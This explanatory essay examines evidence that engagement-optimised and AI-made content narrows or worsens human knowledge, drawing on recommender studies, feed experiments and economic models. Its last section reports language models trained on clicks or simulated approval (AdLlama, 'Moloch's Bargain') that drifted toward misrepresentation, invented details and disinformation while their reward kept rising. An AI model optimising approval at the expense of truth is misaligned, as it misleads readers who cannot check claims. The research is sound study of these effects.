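# Whether engagement-optimised AI content degrades human knowledge, writing and cultural practice over time

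## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

Engagement is the measurable reaction to content, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Content is engagement-optimised if somebody has selected, ranked or generated it to increase any of these measures. Social media companies and advertisers did this for years before chatbots could write essays. Since about 2022, AI systems have also generated some of the text, images and video, and their developers tune many of these systems to win users' approval. Critics claim that, over years, the combined effect narrows or worsens what people read, write, know and treat as good practice.

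That claim combines several others, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) describe a threat to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. They trace it to AI that persuades or manipulates, to people who hand their thinking over to AI, and to feedback loops that narrow what people and AI systems draw on. Only some of this involves engagement. A student who lets a chatbot do her homework has handed over her thinking, even if the chatbot is honest and dull. According to the paper, AI could also improve how people reason to an unprecedented degree, though not by default.

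### A recipe site

The owner of an imaginary recipe site earns her living from advertising, so her income depends on visits. At first, her lentil soup page has a list of ingredients, eight steps and a warning that green lentils need longer than red ones. She tries two headlines and keeps the one that draws more clicks, then does the same with the photograph, the opening and the order of the parts. A year later, visits have doubled. The headline now promises the only lentil soup anyone will ever need, and six hundred words about a grandmother come before the ingredients. The warning about green lentils is gone because it never drew any clicks.

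If the owner asked her visitors, most would probably say they want the recipe at the top. That is their stated preference, which can differ from what they click on. The difference matters because much of her traffic comes through recommender systems, software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. These systems work from a record of clicks, which doesn't include how the soup turned out.

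Suppose she then stops writing and gives the job to a language model, a system that can write text because it was trained to predict it. Several numbers may now shape the page. Training lowers the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so a model with a low loss is good at predicting how lentil soup recipes usually go. In preference tuning, the model's makers train it further so that its answers score higher with human raters or users. The owner could also tune for clicks directly. She would use her old pages and their click counts to train a reward model, which predicts which of several texts people will prefer or click, and then use its scores to train the model that writes. None of these numbers measures whether the recipe works, though each may be correlated with it.

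AI-made content is anything AI has generated or substantially edited, whatever its quality. It isn't always engagement-optimised. For example, a plain recipe might come from a model that nobody tuned for clicks. Content can also be engagement-optimised without AI, as the owner's page heavily was after its year of headline tests. Most research concerns AI-made content in general, and a finding that such content does harm would not by itself show that optimising for engagement causes the harm.

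### The loop

A worse soup page is a small loss. The argument that losses build up over years depends on a loop:

1. Engineers or site owners tune a system to a measure, here clicks.
2. Recommender systems put the pages that score well in front of more people.
3. Other recipe writers notice which pages do well and copy them, grandmother included.
4. Home cooks who read those pages learn from them what lentil soup is, and how people write about it.
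5. AI companies collect the pages as training data, and later models produce more of the same.

Ranking by reaction is easy to observe. *What is AI slop?*, by the Cambridge psychologists Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Kyrychenko (2025), opens with a Reddit post from May 2025 in which a wife asks whether she was wrong to tell her husband's affair partner's fiancé about the affair. The post quickly drew 6,200 upvotes and more than 900 comments, which put it on Reddit's front page. The psychologists think an AI very likely wrote it, because of its stock phrases and unrealistic plot. These signs don't prove it, but the votes would have put the post on the front page whoever wrote it, and whether or not any of it happened.

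Experimental evidence supports the step in which people learn from AI output. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. The AI systems amplified biases and the participants adopted them, so small errors of judgement grew into much larger ones. The errors grew significantly more than when people interacted with other people, and participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. However, these were judgement tasks, which are very different from cookery or prose style, and the reported mechanism does not depend on engagement. People would presumably absorb a bias from an AI system whether it was tuned for clicks or for something else.

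The most speculative part of the loop is the return of AI output into AI systems. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a dynamic that could emerge in news, in which an AI system reports a story, other AI systems take in the report and spread it, and the shared stock of evidence fills with material that no one checked against the world. A related fear is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose variety or accuracy.

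The full loop needs every step to hold, but the early steps can do damage without the later ones. If writers copy the winning page, cooks who follow it can ruin their green lentils even if no model ever trains on the recipe.

### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), described the general worry in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. He argues that trial and error works well for goals people can measure and badly for goals they cannot, and that machine learning widens this gap because it is a very powerful kind of trial and error. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, because persuasion can be measured. At first, pursuing the measurable goal also advances the real one. Later it no longer does, and by then people may struggle to say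 what has gone wrong, because such systems also influence the arguments and institutions people would use to correct it. Christiano called this a slow-rolling catastrophe, but in the discussion that followed he wrote that he expected people to do well enough to avoid it.

His essay is about whole societies, and the recipe site is a very small instance. The mechanism underneath is older than AI and goes by the name of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe it as the case in which people use a helpful metric so hard that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". There is a large difference between those two adjectives, and a little arithmetic brings it out. Let the clicks a draft page wins be

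C = U + T

where U is how useful the page is and T is how tempting it looks. If U and T vary independently and in the same way from draft to draft, then a draft that scores ten points above average in clicks is, on average, five points above average in usefulness. Choosing by clicks wastes half the effort, and readers still end up with a better page. For them to end up with a worse one, temptation has to come at the expense of usefulness, as it does once the grandmother pushes the ingredients off the screen. So it is not enough for critics to show that clicks are an imperfect measure of value. They have to show that the two have started to pull apart.

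One objection is that companies that do this will lose business. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that an organisation that optimises for keeping customers in the short term will lose them in the long term. The post acknowledges that the worry is greater where success depends on people who look only at easily measured numbers, and gives politicians as an example. Advertisers who pay by the visit seem to judge in much the same way. The objection also assumes that customers can tell when they got a bad deal. A cook whose lentils turn out hard will notice at dinner and may go elsewhere next time, but someone who reads a tempting and mistaken page about the causes of a war may never learn that it was wrong.

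### Four ways to get worse

"Degradation" is too vague to measure. It splits into four outcomes, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Researchers use the term homogenisation for a loss of variety, in which works by different people or groups become more alike. They could test for this by collecting a thousand lentil soup recipes from each of several years and measuring how much they differ within each year. Accuracy is a separate matter, which they could test by checking whether the stated cooking times work. Accuracy can improve while variety falls. For example, if every site came to give the same correct temperature for cooking chicken, recipes would vary less and cooks would be safer.

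Less upkeep of shared sources would affect the knowledge commons, meaning knowledge that many people contribute to and anyone can use, such as Wikipedia or a public question-and-answer site. The evidence would be a fall in the number of contributors, new answers and corrections. A cook who asks a chatbot why her soup is bitter may get a good answer, but she adds no public question or answer for the next person to find. Weaker skills or standards would show in what people can do unaided and in what they accept as good work. The theory of knowledge collapse combines these last two outcomes, predicting that a society's common knowledge will decline because people rely on AI instead of learning and sharing.

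Lists of AI's dangers tend to mix these together. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* lists nearly the same four: distortion, a contaminated commons, collective cognitive atrophy and homogenisation. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford and her colleagues, whose work features in the Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet*, warn of collective, cumulative harms, including more uniform information and errors that enter shared records such as Wikipedia. An error in Wikipedia makes it less accurate and also creates work for the people who maintain it, who may correct the error within an hour if there are enough of them.

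Variety is also hard to assess because it depends on what one compares. Yang and colleagues hold that feedback loops already drive homogenisation and may also lead to fragmentation. Both could happen at once if vegetarians' recipes grew more alike, and hunters' recipes did too, while the two groups' recipes drifted apart. An average over all recipes might then show no change.

### Style, taste and slop

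Many complaints about AI-made content are about how it sounds, but a change in style is not in itself a loss. If recipe writers switch from one kind of opening to another, their recipes may be as varied and as good as before. The change reduces variety if every writer adopts the same opening, and it reduces accuracy if the opening replaces information the cook needs, such as a warning about green lentils.

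History gives some reason for patience. Scientific American recounts how, after Gutenberg, British printers sold chapbooks and ballads for pennies. Ballads hung on alehouse walls and reached people who could not read, because others sang them aloud. Some of this printing was drivel, but it also carried news to places that expensive books seldom reached, and it inspired Shakespeare and Coleridge. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of the critic Clement Greenberg, who in 1939 condemned formulaic commercial culture as kitsch, singling out Tin Pan Alley songs and the painter Norman Rockwell. The songs are now known as the "Great American Songbook", and Rockwell has a museum. These examples show that critics' contempt is poor evidence of decline, but they are cases that turned out well, so they cannot show that today's flood of content will also come to be valued.

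That flood is called "slop", Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025. The dictionary's definition, which the law professor Daniel Solove quotes in *What's AI Slop?* (2026), is "digital content of low quality" that people produce using AI, usually in quantity. Kommers and colleagues doubt that any formal definition can separate slop from everything else, but they describe three typical features: a surface competence with little beneath it, far less effort than the work would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. Here, AI slop means AI-made content judged to be low in effort or value, usually produced in bulk. This definition includes "judged" because people disagree about which content counts as slop. Even so, *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute of Global Politics, reports on a March 2026 meeting at Columbia University that used "slop" in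 its title. Twenty people, some of them from social media and AI companies, met to define how AI-made content affects the information people share.

Ordinary users disagree as well. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) sorted online discussions of slop by theme and found that people agreed fairly well that slop is defective and invasive content, but not on how to feel about it. The study counted 68 instances of enjoyment, including guilty pleasure and laughter, and 24 of people taking back control through actions such as blocking, boycotting and cancelling. Because these counts come from online discussions, they can't be used to estimate opinion in general.

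Readers also apply the label to people who have not used AI. *Accusations of 'AI Slop' Don't Screen for AI Text* tracked such accusations on two platforms. The share of them that used a pejorative label rose more than tenfold, while older words for fakery, such as "shill" and "astroturf", showed no such rise. The study then compared human-written texts that drew the accusation with similar ones that did not. The features of prose that statistically separate AI text from human text did not predict which ones drew it. So a count of slop complaints is a poor measure of how much AI-made text there is, or how bad it is. LinkedIn has nonetheless introduced a "Seems Like AI Slop" button, according to 404 Media's *AI Slop* news page, and a count of its presses will have the same flaw if users press it on the same grounds as the accusers.

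So and Long (2026), in *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop*, go further and argue that the value or harm of an item depends on its social context: who makes it, who responds to it and why. They argue that the real breakdown is in people's ability to judge, because polish is no longer a sign of competence. They seem right about polish, but the claim about social context is less convincing as a general rule, because a cooking time that leaves beans toxic is harmful whoever posts it and for whatever reason.

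There is also an economic argument that slop could increase the variety of content. Kommers and colleagues argue that people want more content than humans can supply, since most niche interests are too small to repay the cost of serving them. When a page costs almost nothing to generate, even a soup recipe for one person with an onion allergy and a camping stove becomes worth making. This argument relies on the idea that people want what they consume, which the gap between clicks and stated preferences gives us a reason to doubt.

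### Three tests for the evidence

Showing that AI caused a change requires a fair comparison without AI. Recipes from 2026 may be more alike than recipes from 2016, but search engines, phones and food fashions also changed in those years. A fair comparison keeps such factors the same, for example by giving a language model to a randomly chosen group of cooks and asking all the cooks, with or without it, to write a recipe. The evidence on AI's dangers often lacks such a comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers of research published before December 2025, calls the evidence base uneven. It finds robust empirical evidence for some risks, including harms from AI-generated media, but modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory for others. The support for claims about slow cultural change over decades is much closer to the second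 kind.

A study needs to test whether the effect lasts after people stop using the tool. A cook who follows her phone's suggestions may make a conventional soup tonight. If she makes the same soup next month without the phone, she has learned something, for better or worse. If she goes back to her old recipe, the tool changed that one soup but not how she cooks. Both results matter, but only a lasting effect supports a claim about weaker skills. An effect that disappears without the tool can still add up if people keep using it, so a study also has to report how people use the tool in practice.

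*Did optimising for engagement cause the effect, or did the use of AI alone?* The two usually occur together. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog that collects definitions, quotes a description of automated YouTube channels, blogs and social media accounts that exist only to make money. Wachter also links the two in her remarks to the Reuters Institute, saying that developers train language models to be engaging, helpful and profitable. An essay in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy* points out that content farming, the bulk production of pages or videos to catch traffic, predates generative AI, and argues that what matters is how AI changed the incentives to do it.

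To separate the causes, a researcher would need four versions of the lentil soup page: one by a person writing freely, one by a person trying to get clicks, one by an ordinary language model and one by a model tuned for clicks. If both AI pages serve readers equally badly, and worse than both human pages, the tuning is not the cause. If the two pages written for clicks are the ones that serve readers badly, the cause is the pursuit of engagement, and the problem would exist without AI. Combining AI with the pursuit of clicks may also be worse than either alone, for instance because AI lets the page's owner test ten thousand headlines instead of two. Most research so far compares people who use AI with people who do not, and does not examine the tuning.

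## What does ranking by engagement do to what people see and what creators make?

Research on social media feeds examines what optimising for engagement does. Platforms ranked posts by engagement for years while people still wrote nearly all of them, so researchers can compare ranked and unranked feeds to measure the effect of ranking, with little AI-made content to confuse the result.

### How a feed turns reactions into an order

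Someone who opens the Explore page on Instagram could in principle see any of billions of posts. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes how the company, which owns Instagram and Facebook, gets from there to a screenful. Quick methods pull out some thousands of candidates, for example posts that resemble ones the user has liked. A light model cuts these down, and a heavier model takes the best hundred and estimates how likely this user is to click each one, like it, ask to see less of it, and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

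Score = a × (chance of a click) + b × (chance of a like) − c × (chance of a "see less") + …

Suppose the weights a, b and c are 1, 4 and 5. A plain video about lentil soup has a 10% chance of a click, a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a "see less", so it scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. A more sensational video, with chances of 20%, 3% and 2%, scores 0.20 + 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.22 and ranks lower. If engineers halve the weight on likes, the scores become 0.15 and 0.16, and the sensational video moves to the top, although neither the videos nor the user has changed.

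Engineers set the weights by trying different values and watching the company's metrics, many of which also measure engagement. Engagement is therefore both what the models predict and part of how engineers choose between formulas.

The formula is from 2023, but Meta still ranks content in much the same way. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists predictions of how long a user will watch a short video, whether she will like, finish or hide it, and whether she will go on to another. It says the system ranks reels by a single relevance score. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* includes a prediction of whether a user will take the audio from a reel and use it in one of her own. If that prediction counts in a reel's favour, as it presumably does, Instagram directly rewards reels that other people are likely to copy.

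Some of the signals in these scores measure something other than attention. X, formerly Twitter, subtracts points for signs of displeasure. Social Media Today gives weights of −234 for a predicted report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* includes an estimate, produced entirely by a language model, of how informative a post is. A feed can therefore rank by engagement to a greater or lesser degree. But if a reader finishes an irritating post and moves on without pressing any button, most of these signals will be the same as if they had enjoyed it.

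Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that models trained only on signals such as likes and watch time tend to recommend videos with high short-term value that miss people's true interests. The company asked randomly chosen users how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. When its earlier rules marked a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. For a model trained on the survey answers, the figure was 63.2%. Meta now uses this model's scores to give some videos a modest boost and demote others. It tested the change on over 10 million users, comparing those who got the new ranking with those who did not. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, and engagement also rose, by 5.2%.

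Meta still cites the older measures to investors. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, announced the company's largest improvement to Reels ranking ever shipped in a single release, which raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. She described the gains in reshares and time spent as "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". Six months earlier, the company's engineers had explained why time spent can be a poor indicator of how well content matches users.

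### What Twitter's ranking added

The best direct measurement of what engagement ranking selects comes from Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, so they could not easily tell which feed each came from. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards.

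The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much ratings usually vary from tweet to tweet). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was larger, at 0.75. After reading the algorithm's selection, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side, but they also reported feeling a little happier.

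For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations, although Twitter's internal experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. This supports critics of engagement ranking because it shows that, on a real platform, what increases engagement can differ from what people say they want.

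The study covered only two weeks. Its participants came from an online crowd-working site and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The platform has also changed since then. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the code X published in January 2026 uses an architecture taken from xAI's Grok-1 language model. The study also did not check whether any tweet was true. An angry tweet may be accurate, so the results show a change in tone and hostility but not whether readers were worse informed.

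The measured effect is probably too small, because the algorithm had already partly shaped the chronological feed used for comparison. Over months, an algorithm influences which accounts people follow, and authors learn what it rewards.

### Quality and bait

There is some evidence that authors learn from the engagement their posts get. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that people whose outraged tweets drew more likes and shares than usual were more likely to express outrage later. People may adapt this way without planning to, though someone who earns a living from an audience will probably do it deliberately. Researchers have studied the economics of that deliberate adaptation in some detail.

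Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators as players in a game. Each makes one item and decides how much quality to put into it and how many cheap tricks, such as a sensational headline. The platform shows each user the item with the highest engagement, leaving out any that would be worse for her than doing something else. A creator earns a fixed amount for each user who sees her item, and pays her costs whether or not anyone does. The key assumptions are these:

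- Quality and tricks both raise engagement, but tricks raise it more cheaply.
- Quality makes the item more valuable to the user and tricks make it less valuable.
- Users can tell what an item is worth to them, and they leave if its value falls below zero.

Suppose engagement equals quality plus bait, and value to the user equals quality minus bait. Each unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort to produce, and each unit of bait takes 0.2. One cook publishes a carefully tested soup recipe with quality 4 and no bait. It takes 4 units of effort, scores 4 for engagement and would give the user a value of 4. Her rival publishes one with quality 3 and bait 3. His takes 3.6 units of effort and scores 6 for engagement, so the platform shows his. Its value to the user is 0, so she is as well off as if she had stayed away.

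The rival cannot just add more bait, because the user would leave at 3.1. He first has to make a better recipe. This explains the paper's finding that, when users are all alike, the items with the most bait also have the highest quality. For example, the best-researched page on the site may also have the most baiting headline. Engagement can therefore be a good guide to an item's quality even when it is useless for judging what the reader gets from it.

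Neither cook can settle on one combination of quality and bait, since the other could always beat it with slightly more of both. In equilibrium, where neither gains by changing plan, they choose at random from a range. If being shown is worth 6, each cook picks a quality anywhere from 0 to 5 and an equal amount of bait. The winning page has an average quality of about 3.3 but gives the user no net benefit. If the platform could observe quality and rank by it alone, the winning page would have an average quality of 4 and no bait, so the user would get the full 4.

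#### Why dearer tricks can make things worse

In the model, making bait more expensive lowers the quality of what people read. The winner's average quality is 4 when bait is free, 3.3 when a unit costs 0.2, and about 2.7 when it costs 0.5. Competition forces each cook to buy bait along with quality, so she can't spend that money on testing soup.

Immorlica and her co-authors conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which saves creators the effort of working out how to game them. Twitter did so in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* calls a first for a major social media platform. But the recipe example shows that readers might gain little from this. When bait takes no effort to add, the winning recipe is better, but it also has exactly enough extra bait to cancel the improvement.

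#### When random recommendation is better

If a platform instead picks at random among the items worth seeing, creators have no reason to put effort into either quality or bait, and the user gets only the value an item has without that effort. In the example so far that value is zero, so random recommendation is no better for her than engagement ranking.

Now suppose that a bare list of ingredients, which takes a minute to write, is worth 1 to her. Under random recommendation she gets that value of 1. Under engagement ranking the cooks add bait until that value is gone too, and she gets less than a thousandth of a unit on average. When users are all alike, random recommendation is strictly better for them whenever effortless content has some positive value. The result is less clear when users differ in how much bait they tolerate. In a version of the model based on watch time, with two types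 of user, engagement ranking can be better for users if the types are similar, and random recommendation can be better if they differ a lot.

#### When the platform loses as well

Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, if there are many types of user with well-separated levels of tolerance. Each creator then aims at a small group, has little to gain from winning it and invests little in quality. The effect disappears when users are identical. In Meta's survey experiment, engagement rose after the company gave weight to people's answers, which is consistent with this result. The experiment can't confirm the mechanism, though, because it compared groups of users on the same platform, and creators had little reason to change what they made.

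The authors looked for their predicted link between quality and tricks in data from the Twitter audit, measuring tricks by a tweet's anger and quality by its number of favourites. The two were weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for the prediction because favourites are themselves a form of engagement, and the same correlation would appear if people favourited angry tweets regardless of quality.

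The model's reliability depends mostly on how realistic its readers are. In the model, readers always know what a page is worth to them, so they can't be tricked into a loss. Real readers often can't tell, as with the mistaken page about the causes of a war, so the model understates the harm of engagement ranking for such pages. It is probably too pessimistic about creators, because it assumes they care only about being shown. Many cooks would be ashamed to publish a bad recipe and want their readers to come back.

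In the same model, if AI halved the cost of both quality and bait, the winning content would have twice as much of each, and the user would still get nothing. On Meta's July 2026 call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company's image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to its feeds. In the model, the value of such an expansion to users depends much more on how videos are ranked than on who or what makes them.

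### Do recommenders narrow what people consume?

Whether ranking by engagement also narrows the range of content people consume depends on whose consumption one measures.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated users who chose items partly because a system had recommended them. The system then learned from those choices as if they reflected only the users' tastes. Over repeated rounds, the users' behaviour became more alike than their tastes warranted, with no benefit to them. The simulation shows that such a loop can homogenise people's choices, but the strength of the effect on a real service depends on how closely people follow recommendations, which a simulation has to assume.

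Data from Spotify partly support the same conclusion. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), Anderson, Maystre and colleagues found that listening driven by recommendations was less varied than listening people chose for themselves. Users whose taste broadened over time also tended to come to rely less on the algorithm. But people who want to explore may be more likely to look for music themselves, so the difference could come from the listeners rather than the algorithm.

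*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which Spotify gave some users personalised podcast recommendations and gave others the podcasts most popular with people of similar age and background. Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed by about 29%. It made each person's listening about 12% less diverse, but listening across all users became about 6% more diverse because users differed more from one another in what they streamed.

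So the same recommender narrowed each person's range and widened the group's. That fits poorly with the idea that algorithms are giving everybody the same culture, and better with fragmentation. How diverse a recommender looks also depends on what it replaces, because a chart of the most popular items is very uniform and almost any personalisation will look diverse beside it. Meta likewise reports that adding survey answers to its Reels ranking increased delivery of niche videos and reduced generic recommendations based on popularity.

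Ranking by engagement could also make creators' work either more varied or more alike. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models creators who compete for recommendations by choosing what kind of item to make. In the model, creators are more likely to specialise when users' tastes differ a lot and when it is hard to be good at everything at once. Otherwise, they may all work in the same genre.

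None of this work isolates the effect of optimising for engagement. The Spotify experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, and personalising by what people said they wanted might narrow their listening just as much.

### Do feeds change what people think?

The largest test of whether ranked feeds make people more polarised over time found no sign that they do. Such an effect would be expected if ranked feeds contain more hostility and people feel more hostile just after reading them. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports the experiment, in which Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election campaign. The study covers more than 20,000 people on each platform.

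People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. On both platforms, however, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. They were no less polarised than people with the usual feed, either on the issues or in their feelings about the other party, and they knew about as much about politics.

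This does not contradict the Twitter audit, which measured how people felt immediately after each tweet, because those feelings may fade within hours. Three months may also be too short to undo opinions formed over years, particularly during a presidential election that people were hearing about everywhere else.

The experiment also coincided with changes to Meta's ordinary algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues argued in a 2024 letter to *Science* that emergency measures around the election had temporarily reduced misinformation in the standard feed. If so, the experiment compared chronological order with a feed that contained less misinformation than usual, and its finding about untrustworthy sources may not hold in ordinary months.

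A more targeted experiment did find an effect on attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved them up or down. After ten days, people who had seen fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who had seen more felt colder by a similar amount. These changes are small, but ten days is a short time. The experiment also changed only one aspect of the feed, whereas the chronological feed on Facebook had changed many, some for the better and some for the worse, and those effects may have cancelled out.

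All of these experiments changed the feeds of some individuals and left everyone else's as they were. Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook experiment therefore misses an indirect effect, because a ranking algorithm can also affect attitudes by changing what people write. The users with chronological feeds in 2020 were still reading posts by authors who had spent years learning what Facebook's algorithm rewarded. If engagement ranking affects users mainly by changing what creators make, as the clickbait model implies, then it affected both groups in the experiment to much the same degree.

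## What happens to a language model trained on clicks or approval?

A feed that ranks by engagement can only choose among existing posts, and creators learn what it rewards by posting and watching their engagement numbers. A language model trained on the same numbers writes the posts itself. During training, it can try far more wordings than any creator could, including some that a person would be ashamed to publish under their own name.

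### AdLlama

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests other versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chooses which to run. The first models behind the tool learned by imitating sample rewrites. Meta then trained a successor, AdLlama, on clicks (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

Many advertisers had already tested several human-written texts with the same image, title and target audience, so any difference in clicks probably came from the words. The team made about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text, and marked the ad with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner.

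They then fitted a reward model to the pairs. It gives each text a score r, and the fitting adjusts the scores so that they predict the winners through this formula:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores one point higher has a 73% chance. The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen before. That is not much better than chance, but a small edge can be worth a lot over millions of ads.

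The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces something, receives a score and changes so as to score higher. The language model wrote new versions of an ad x, the reward model scored each version y, and training raised the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

- The reward r(x, y) is the score for how well the text should attract clicks.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from that of a fixed reference model, normally the one that training started from. It discourages strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.
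- The length term counts the word pieces in the ad. The team added it because the model tended to write ads that were too long.
- β and α set how much the two penalties count.

Suppose one draft for a bookshop has a reward of 1.5 and loses 0.2 for drift and 0.3 for length, which leaves 1.0. A pushier draft has a reward of 1.8 but loses 0.45 for drift and 0.4 for length, which leaves 0.95. Training favours the calmer draft, although the reward model predicts fewer clicks for it.

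No term in the formula depends on whether the ad is true. The drift penalty helps a little if the reference model seldom invents things. Even with both penalties, the reward kept rising after the text started becoming irrelevant or repetitive. The team therefore used a version from earlier in training, which they chose using a second reward model and a small number of human judgements.

They tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad variations. Half the advertisers, chosen at random, got AdLlama and the rest got the imitation model. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. If the models were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but no more ads.

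Both groups had an AI tool, so this experiment separates the effect of training on clicks from the effect of using AI. It provides little evidence about harm, because the team did not measure whether the ads were accurate or whether they became more alike, as texts can after preference tuning. The team left creativity and the diversity of ads to future work. Advertisers had to approve every text, which gives some protection because they know facts such as their own opening hours, but they may well approve an exaggeration that benefits them.

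### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for harm using simulated audiences. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty audience members, each with a short biography, and chose between pairs of texts. Some of the audience members were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

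El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce only the texts that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the texts. Both methods made the models more successful with the simulated audience in all three tasks, although Qwen's gains in sales were tiny.

GPT-4o then checked texts about products, candidates and news that the models had not trained on for five kinds of harm. These are the shares it flagged before training and after text feedback:

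| Harm | Qwen | Relative change | Llama | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% → 29.87% | +12% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +40% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

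Nine of the ten rates rose, and rejection fine-tuning moved all ten in the same directions. Qwen's 189% rise in social media disinformation stands out, but it was an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama went from about 80 posts to 57, so Qwen still had the lower rate after training. El and Zou report an average rise of 71% for this harm across both models and both methods, but that is an average of percentages, and Qwen's are large because it started so low. The average rate rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, or by about 11%.

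"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what this check detects, which is only figures in a text that do not appear in the source. It catches some real errors, such as a post that raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from "at least 78" to 80. But it also flags correct figures that the model got from elsewhere, and it misses false claims that contain no figures. The check for populism searches for phrases such as "take back", which some candidates would have used anyway.

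#### How far to trust a simulated audience

A simulated audience can show what training rewards when readers have no way to check a claim. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not give the material. Naming a material sounds better than naming none, and the simulated shoppers never received the case to check it. The simulation leaves out that real shoppers can return the case and leave a bad review.

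The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the work with audience members defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, by 19% and 18% on average. Election disinformation showed no average change, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

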